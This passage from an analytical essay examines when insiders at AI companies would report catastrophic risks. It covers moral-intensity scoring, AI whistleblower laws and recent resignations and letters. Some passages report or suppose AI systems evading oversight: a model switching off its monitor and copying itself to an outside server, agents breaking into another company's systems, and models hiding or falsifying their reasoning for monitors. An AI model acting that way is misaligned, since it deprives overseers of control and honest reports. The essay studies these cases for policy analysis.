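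The observer may also doubt that a report would help. If she thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of preventing 10,000 otherwise certain deaths, she can expect to save 500 lives, which gives a score of about 2.7, so she stays silent. With a 50 per cent chance, the score is about 3.7 and she reports. Masser and Brown found that people were generally more willing to report when they thought it would bring about change. If the disaster itself has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, that probability is multiplied by the report's chance of preventing it. A report with a 5 per cent chance of success then saves only five expected lives, for a score of 0.7.

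This model leaves out much that matters in a real decision. It counts only deaths, so a manager's lie or a broken law adds nothing. The observer has no loyalty to the manager and can't resign or quietly ask questions first. Her threshold for reporting also stays the same between deciding to report and doing it. *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors* argues that people's state of mind can differ between those two moments. For example, an engineer might decide on Sunday that the leak is intolerable and must be reported, then spend Monday morning worrying about her mortgage.

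### Inside or outside the organisation

Near and Miceli expected that people would seldom take minor matters outside the organisation. In the threshold model, this means that an external report usually has a higher threshold than an internal one, so graver wrongs should lead to more external reports.

In Masser and Brown's study, people preferred to report internally in every situation, including the serious ones. Seriousness could still make people more likely to report externally. Suppose that out of 100 observers of a minor wrong, 30 report it internally and three externally, while for a grave wrong the numbers are 60 and 12. External reporting quadruples, but internal reporting is still five times as common.

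Pulungan and colleagues found that people who thought the corruption more serious were more willing to report it to an outside body, but the researchers did not ask about internal reporting. Those people might have been just as willing to tell a senior manager. To find out whether seriousness affects which channel people choose, a researcher would have to vary the seriousness and let participants choose between channels.

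Iwasaki argues in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that a wish to benefit others motivates both internal and external reporting. If so, a more serious wrong might increase both without changing the balance between them. That balance may depend more on whether people trust their organisation. Latan and colleagues argue that people who feel protected tend to report internally, while those with weak protection report externally or anonymously. They also suggest that people tend to report very serious wrongs anonymously to avoid retaliation, in which case they would be responding to the personal risk as well as the seriousness of the wrong.

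Many observers use more than one channel, and most of the external whistleblowers in the 2010 federal survey had also reported internally. Seriousness may matter most after an internal report has failed. An engineer might drop the matter if her manager ignored a report about a faulty thermostat, but go to the regulator if he ignored one about carbon monoxide.

### When graver wrongs are more dangerous to report

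So far, the threshold has stayed the same no matter how serious the wrong was. Khan and colleagues say that retaliation follows when a wrong is serious and the wrongdoer is powerful. They did not test this, but it is plausible. A manager who could go to prison has more reason to discredit the engineer than one who could be reprimanded, and his company may help him if the truth would force it to recall every boiler.

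Reporting a serious wrong can also be safer, because journalists, lawyers and regulators are more likely to take an interest and an employer may hesitate to punish someone the public admires. But that protection usually comes after the story is out, and the engineer may first have to get through several months of internal complaints.

Suppose the threshold starts at 1.5 and rises by half a point for each point of felt seriousness. For 10,000 certain deaths, felt seriousness is 4 and the threshold is 3.5, so the observer still reports, but felt seriousness exceeds the threshold by half a point instead of a full one. If the threshold rose as fast as felt seriousness, she would be no more likely to report a more serious wrong.

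An experimenter can make the flour dust deadlier without making the general manager more vindictive, but in a real mill both might change together. If federal employees faced more risk in reporting dangers to the public than in reporting thefts of government property, the gap between the two in the 1992 survey would understate how much seriousness matters on its own.

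## Would catastrophic AI risks seem serious enough to report?

An employee of an AI developer who discovers that a manager hid one failed safety test may have a stronger reason to report than a colleague who thinks AI could kill everyone, even if both fear the same catastrophe. The employee knows of a definite act that nearly everyone would call wrong. The colleague's concern is an opinion about a whole industry, and many experts disagree with it.

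A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable damage. Insiders can come across such a risk in very different forms, and Jones's six components give some idea of which would feel serious.

### Four cases

An employee at a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models might have only a general belief that her company and its rivals are moving too fast to keep AI under control. She would base this belief on published research and on what she sees the models do.

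She might instead learn that her manager left a test result out of the safety report on a new model. In the test, the model gave testers expert help with making a biological weapon. The company plans to release it next month.

Or she might learn that a model the company was using internally had switched off the software monitoring it and copied itself to an outside server. Staff shut the model down six hours later. Nobody was hurt, and the managers decided to tell no one outside the company.

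Finally, suppose the major powers have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and she works on a secret government project that is using ten times the limit.

The table scores each case from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Component | General belief | Hidden test | Incident | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social consensus | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
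| Probability of effect | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Temporal immediacy | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Proximity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concentration of effect | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These scores are judgments about how a fairly typical employee would see each case, not measurements. Someone else could reasonably score most of the cases a point higher or lower.

The cases differ little in magnitude because all of them could end in mass death. The general belief and the secret project score 5 because both involve the fear that a system nobody can control might kill everyone. The other two cases score 4 because a biological weapon might kill millions and a model that escaped again might do only limited damage. People's concern grows so slowly with the number of deaths that the employee may not feel the difference.

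Social consensus varies much more. Almost anyone would condemn a manager for hiding evidence that a product could help somebody make a biological weapon. People would probably agree that the incident was alarming, but staff did stop the model, and people might disagree about whether the managers had to tell anyone. The secret project gets 3 as a compromise, because foreign governments would call it a plain breach but her colleagues have presumably decided that it is justified. The general belief gets 2 because experts are divided over how fast AI should develop.

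The hidden test and the secret project get 3 for probability. The acts are certain, but a catastrophe would also require someone to succeed in making a weapon with the model's help, or the oversized model to prove uncontrollable. The incident gets 4 because a model has already escaped its monitoring once. Near misses often reassure people, though, so an employee who took the shutdown as proof that the safeguards work might give it 2.

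The general belief scores 2 because the feared systems may not exist yet, but this score is hard to defend logically. The chance that AI development as a whole ends in catastrophe can't be lower than the chance that a single hidden test result leads to catastrophe, since the first includes the second. People often judge the more specific event to be more likely. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood from any cause anywhere in North America. A hidden test result gives the employee a similarly detailed story to imagine.

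The hidden test and the incident get 4 for immediacy because the release is a month away and another escape could happen any day. The secret project gets 3 because training the oversized model will take several months. The general belief gets 2 because nobody can put a date on the catastrophe. Proximity is the same in every case, since the victims would be mostly strangers but would include her own family.

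Concentration is low in every case. The hidden test and the incident score 2 instead of 1 only because an attack or a runaway model might harm one city or one group of companies first. Linking the danger to a definite act therefore does little to concentrate the harm. It does concentrate responsibility, because a particular manager hid a particular result. Jones's model has no component for responsibility, but having a definite act to attribute to someone gives the employee something to report.

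Adding up the scores gives 15 for the general belief, 21 for the hidden test, 20 for the incident and 18 for the secret project. Multiplying them gives 120, 1,440, 1,152 and 405. The ranking is the same, but the hidden test is 1.4 times as intense as the general belief if the scores are added and 12 times as intense if they are multiplied, and Jones never specified which to use. On magnitude and social consensus, the two components with the most consistent support, the hidden test scores 4 and 5 while the general belief scores 5 and 2.

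### What experts and the public think

The low scores for the general belief depend partly on what other people think. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, thought the chance was at least 10 per cent.

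AI researchers were split on whether AI progress should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked them what speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose a slower speed, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. So a researcher can think that AI might kill everyone without thinking that companies are developing it too quickly. In Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts seem to agree broadly that the danger deserves attention, but not that building the technology is wrong.

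The American public is more worried about AI than experts are. In surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2024, 51 per cent of adults said that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. Opinion is less one-sided in California, the industry's home state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. These surveys asked about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of their jobs rather than a catastrophe. AI has also become far more capable since then, and opinions may have changed.

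For an employee who accepts the median estimate of 5 per cent, the expected harm is 400 million deaths out of a population of eight billion. But she also has to consider what a report would achieve, which might be almost nothing if she can disclose only her opinion. If a report had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would save 400 expected lives. That is still many, but it is below the threshold of 1,000 in the invented example of an observer who weighs seriousness against the personal consequences of reporting.

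### People who chose to work on AI

Real employees may not resemble the typical employee in the table. People who work on AI safety often chose the field because they expected powerful AI to arrive soon and go badly. For them the harm may feel near, likely and personal.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI systems that do not do what their developers intended was 30 per cent, six times the median in the much larger survey of conference researchers. However, the questions differed, and the most worried people may have been the most likely to answer.

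Suppose such a person scores the general belief 4 each on probability, immediacy and proximity. Its total rises from 15 to 20, the same as the incident's. But her beliefs would also raise her scores for the other cases, so the general belief would probably still come last. If she thinks advanced AI could easily escape human control within a few years, for example, a model that has already copied itself to an outside server will frighten her more than it frightens her colleagues.

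Working at an AI company might also make the danger feel ordinary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the AI developer Anthropic as acknowledging that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. When an employer says this publicly, an employee who fears a catastrophe has nothing new to reveal. Her colleagues may discuss human extinction and then carry on working as usual, which could make it hard for her to keep treating the risk as an emergency.

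We also don't know whether the people most worried about AI stay at AI companies. Some may refuse to join and others may resign, while those who remain may believe that careful people should build the technology before careless people do. An employee who believes this could rate the risks highly on every component of moral intensity and still think that reporting her company would make things worse.

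### The difference between a risk and a wrong

A risk is a chance of harm, and a wrong is a breach of a duty or standard. They often occur together, but not always. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation with the patient's informed consent takes a risk without doing wrong, while a manager who hides an AI model's failed test does wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as disclosing a wrong, so a danger is not enough by itself. An employee with only a general belief that AI is developing too fast has identified a risk, much as Roger Boisjoly had before the Challenger launch. She could argue that imposing even a 5 per cent chance of death on everyone without their consent is immoral, which would make the whole enterprise a wrong. That is a serious argument, but other people would have to accept both a disputed moral claim and a disputed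 probability. To condemn the manager who hid the failed safety test, they only have to believe that people should not hide such failures.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. They suggest that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity, where researchers report weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

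A different channel may suit employees better when they honestly disagree about risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any AI project run by the US government copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections from staff. Ideally, the panel's members come from outside the objector's chain of command. In the proposed version, a colleague could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. The employee would only have to explain why she thought the danger was greater than her managers did, without accusing anyone.

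Experts seem to think that protecting whistleblowers would help against AI risks, though some expect it to help less with vaguer risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four types of risk. They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Between 66 and 75 per cent agreed that whistleblower protections would effectively reduce each type of risk. But several commented that protections could be less effective for risks to democratic processes or critical sectors such as power and water, because these may be more diffuse or harder to identify.

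The experts were commenting on how well protections would work, not on how serious insiders would find the risks. They also did not describe all catastrophic risks as diffuse. When discussing pre-release safety assessments, several called chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks more concrete and easier to test for than effects on democracy. An employee can much more easily point to a test in which a model helped design a pathogen than to the moment when people started to lose control of their institutions.

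### What the law counts as serious

Many whistleblower laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which American courts have interpreted mostly in cases about federal employees. In one case, a police chief named Teresa Chambers had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads around Washington less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be, which closely matches Jones's probability, immediacy and magnitude. The court also said that a danger should not count if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions.

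AI risks could fail the test of being a substantial and specific danger even when the possible harm is vast. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that their nature and timing are very hard to determine in advance and that experts assess them differently, so an employee may struggle to prove that a risk meets the test. As an alternative, she describes H. Wu's AI whistleblowing proposal, which would also protect an employee who had a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

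Suppose the employee who discovers the hidden test thinks that releasing the model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a biological attack, and that a disclosure would halve that increase. A court might call a 1 per cent chance improbable, but under Wu's proposal she would need only good grounds for thinking that a disclosure would help.

But the proposal as described sets no minimum for how much a disclosure must reduce the risk. An employee who thinks AI is developing too fast could argue that almost any damaging leak would slow her company down and so make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Cutting the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save 40 million lives in expectation, and even a millionth of that reduction would save 40. If the law protected disclosures based on expected harm alone, it would protect nearly all such leaks. Requiring a minimum reduction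 in risk, or the disclosure of particular facts, would prevent this but bring back some of the difficulty of proof.

The most specific threshold in force is in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act's own rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

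Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with human extinction, so magnitude will seldom be the obstacle. The single-incident requirement matters more because it excludes harm that builds up slowly. If AI systems gradually took over so many decisions that people could no longer run their own governments, there might never be a single incident that met the requirement.

SB 53 also makes some broken promises illegal. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For those companies, the law partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified a few months before it was enacted. If the employee who knows about the hidden test can show that her manager violated the framework, she may not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

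The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply nationwide. It was still a bill in July 2026, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The bill would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

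Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that her employer responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The managers in the incident could say that shutting the model down was an appropriate response.

The bill has a much lower threshold for security lapses. It would protect reports of any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI by theft or other means, even if the danger was not substantial. Since the model in the incident copied itself to an outside server, the employee might find it easier to report the incident as a leak of company property than as a threat to the public.

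*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law, so a danger that involves no breach falls outside its purpose. Reports about the EU's AI Act did not automatically qualify for this protection until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Koivula and Koch explain in their guide to the rules that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and that attempts to get round the law also count.

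The AI Act covers danger indirectly, by giving companies duties to manage it. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risks. Hiding a failed test could well breach these obligations. It is less clear what would count as an incident. Koivula and Koch doubt whether a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, also requires an outcome such as a death, serious damage or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss would not count. Under SB 53, by contrast, a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, if this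 materially increases catastrophic risk.

The European Commission will consider reports about more than the directive clearly protects. Through its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations". The text quoted by AIWI, the support group that analysed the American bill, also covers activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. An employee could therefore report a concern and learn later that the directive does not protect her from retaliation for reporting it.

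The next table applies these thresholds to the four cases, leaving aside who is eligible for protection and whom they may tell. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings.

| Case | California's SB 53 | Proposed US Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| General belief | Unlikely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify | Does not qualify without a suspected breach |
| Hidden test | Probably qualifies | Probably qualifies, if the company ignored the danger | Probably qualifies |
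| Incident | Probably qualifies | Probably qualifies, as a security lapse | Unclear, because the model was in internal use |
| Secret project | Does not qualify as a catastrophic risk if it is lawful federal activity | Depends on federal law and on the danger | Unlikely to qualify if it concerns national security |

The general belief gets little legal protection under any of the three sets of rules, and it also scored poorly on Jones's components. The secret project scores fairly high on intensity but may get the least protection of the three definite acts.

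### Breaking an international limit

If a country cheated on an AI agreement by hiding a data centre from satellites, the people working on the project would still know about it. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to detect secret training runs and data centres, including whistleblower reports. A 2025 verification study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues also relied partly on people, including whistleblower programmes, as a check that would still work if monitoring devices on AI chips failed.

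A numerical limit set by treaty would remove several of the doubts that come with a general belief about AI. The employee would not need to know the probability of a catastrophe or decide whether development was too fast, because governments would already have decided what was too dangerous. She would only need to know the limit and how much computing power her project was using. A legal test requirement helps the boiler engineer in the same way, but the treaty would apply worldwide.

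But her employer would be her own country or an organisation working for it. She might see a report to a foreign inspector as treason, and so might her family. Loyalty to a country could well deter people more than loyalty to colleagues does. If she thought a rival country was also cheating, she might regard the project as self-defence. There would then be high social consensus abroad that the breach was wrong, but almost none among her colleagues.

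The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left a few years later, said he had believed that the United States had a similar programme. The case shows that a clear breach with potentially catastrophic consequences can stay largely hidden for more than 15 years despite so many potential witnesses. The long silence doesn't prove that the staff were loyal, since many knew only about their own part of the work and all had reason to fear the authorities.

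Domestic law may not help the employee either. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and a project can break an international agreement without breaking domestic law if the legislature never wrote the agreement into that law. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, proposed that countries signing a nuclear disarmament treaty be required to pass laws making it every citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. An employee who reported a secret AI project under such a law could say that she was obeying her country's rules, although the officials running the project might disagree.

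Inspectors could also make the decision to report easier by interviewing staff. An employee would then not have to find someone to tell or decide on her own that a breach was serious enough. She would have to choose whether to answer a direct question truthfully, though she might still lie, even to a government official.

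## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

More than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public statement about the risk of AI progress running out of control. Very few people are publicly known to have made a formal complaint, and most of them complained about something specific, such as an employment contract or a faulty product. A vast and uncertain risk can therefore move some insiders to speak, but nobody knows how many others share their fears and say nothing.

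Many of these acts are not whistleblowing as Near and Miceli define it. Some insiders disclosed no wrongdoing by their employer, and others disclosed wrongdoing to people who had no power to stop it.

### Objections inside the company

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told three board members that the chief executive, Sam Altman, should not "have the finger on the button" for AI as capable as people. This account comes from Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes a magazine article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The board had already found that Altman had not been open about several matters, including a breach of the company's rules for reviewing models before release. The objection therefore rested partly on specific acts, although Sutskever's main fear was what Altman might do later.

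The board dismissed Altman that November with little explanation. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. Sutskever signed the letter too, lost his seat on the board and left the company the following May. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Few internal objections lead to the removal of a chief executive. This one did, but it failed because the staff did not share it and had heard too little to judge how serious it was.

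Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower complaint. By his account, he wrote a memo saying the company did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and sent it to the board after a security incident. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. He considered this normal practice and said he had first removed anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to the dismissal.

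A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). The Journal, citing anonymous sources, later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but did not say what they had shared or with whom. The three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI defended its decision as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

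We don't know what the researchers shared, so we can't tell whether it concerned any wrongdoing. A company can cite confidentiality whatever its real motive for a dismissal, and an employee can claim that a careless leak was a matter of conscience. California's SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem, so it probably doesn't cover telling an outside safety group.

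### Resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, quit OpenAI in protest in the spring of 2024. RealClearBooks' *Two Paths for A.I* (2025), an excerpt from a magazine article, describes him as convinced that the company was not prepared for the future of its own technology. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. He refused so that he could talk about this general danger, though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

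The exit agreements became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade signers to mention them. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo did not have to lose his shares. But he had expected to lose them when he made his decision, which makes him the clearest example of someone who accepted a large personal loss because of a diffuse risk. The agreements also help explain why there is little record from before 2024, since people who had signed could not speak about the company or say why they were silent.

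Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in the same month. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Within two weeks Leike had a similar job at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Public departures were more common in 2026, and the reasons people gave varied widely.

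| Who left, and when in 2026 | Stated reason | Definite decision or general danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February | A world in peril from AI and other crises | General danger |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February | Advertisements in ChatGPT | Definite decision |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March | A deal with the Pentagon | Definite decision |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI, July | No single incident | Neither |
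| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September | The race to build superintelligence | General danger |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October | Safety by trial and error | Both |

The February departures had little in common, although Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, treated them as a single wave of warnings from people who built safeguards. Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong and said that he might study poetry. Hitzig objected to the advertisements OpenAI had just introduced in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she doubted that the company still wanted to deal with the larger problems AI creates. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

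Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, objected that the company had announced its Pentagon deal before defining any guardrails, according to a summary on daily.dev. OpenAI replied that the deal ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Achiam had worked on safety and policy during nearly nine years at the company, and AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) says he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the large developers. A safety researcher who resigns, as he did, is not necessarily protesting.

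Coxon, by contrast, said that neither of the companies he had worked for was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because their competitors would be less careful.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern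 tended to rise with seniority. A few days later, Joe Benton, who described himself as a former manager at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

If Marks is right about seniority, an Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is hardly dissenting, because the people with the most power over her career may agree with her. Coxon went further and called the company irresponsible as he left.

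### David Robinson's essay

Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails, but that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought those failures were growing along with the systems' abilities. He gave the example of OpenAI's AI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, earlier that year.

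A Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds several details. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before somebody manually stopped the training run. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to borrow methods from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to learn how to make sure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching.

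Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models to add safeguards, and had delayed a release because the model fell short of the company's safety standard.

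The reply is partly compatible with the essay, since Robinson argued that OpenAI makes such corrections only after something has gone wrong. His essay is also more useful to an outsider than a bare warning about extinction. Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers because the public knows so little about matters such as how AI companies secure and test their models. An investigator could ask OpenAI for its records of those two and a half hours, but there are no comparable records for an employee's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

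### Open letters

The first prominent letter from insiders was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

The letter warned of harms up to human extinction but did not accuse any company of a particular wrong. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels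 had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. It said there was a real risk that AI systems that automate AI research would improve faster than people could understand or control them. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Nolan.

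Signing the second letter was much less risky than signing the first, so the growth from 13 signatures to more than 1,300 is weak evidence that insiders have become less afraid to speak. The second letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. This is milder than the headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests, because the letter asked only for the means to slow down. It criticised no employer, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. A junior researcher is unlikely to lose her job for signing a letter that her own chief scientist has also signed.

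The 2026 letter is good evidence that many insiders take the general danger seriously, but weak evidence that they would take personal risks because of it. The 2024 letter had about a hundredth as many signatories, but it is more informative about personal risk, because nearly half of them thought it safer to sign anonymously.

### Anonymous sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted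 the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the danger was real. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

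The allegations fall between a general fear and a definite wrong. A model writing a false account of its reasoning is a definite event, but the article doesn't name the model or give a date, so an outsider can't check it. It is also unclear how many of the sources were employees, because Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates and some were outside the companies. The "many employees" said to hold this view could be half of the staff or a twentieth.

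Anonymity at least reduces one source of bias. A person who resigns in public may want attention or be about to start her own organisation, but an unnamed source gets no fame or following. Her main risk is that the company will identify her, as OpenAI's dismissals in October had just shown.

### Formal reports

The best-known formal complaint about an AI company was about employee agreements rather than the dangers of AI. In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter from anonymous whistleblowers to the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The letter alleged that OpenAI had made employees sign agreements requiring them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. US rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, so the whistleblowers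 had both documents and a law to point to. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit agreements.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent requests. He reported this internally in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. He then posted an open letter, which he took down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to, and wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024 he went to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Microsoft said it had suitable internal channels for such concerns, and soon blocked some of the requests he had complained about. Jones followed the sequence Near and Miceli describe almost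 exactly, starting again with a new recipient each time the last one disappointed him.

William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a federal court to consider their objections to OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain.

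None of this shows how many people have used the laws that took effect in 2026, because reports to an authority are usually confidential. That may be part of the reason why many more essays than formal complaints are publicly known. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

### Why essays and complaints concern different things

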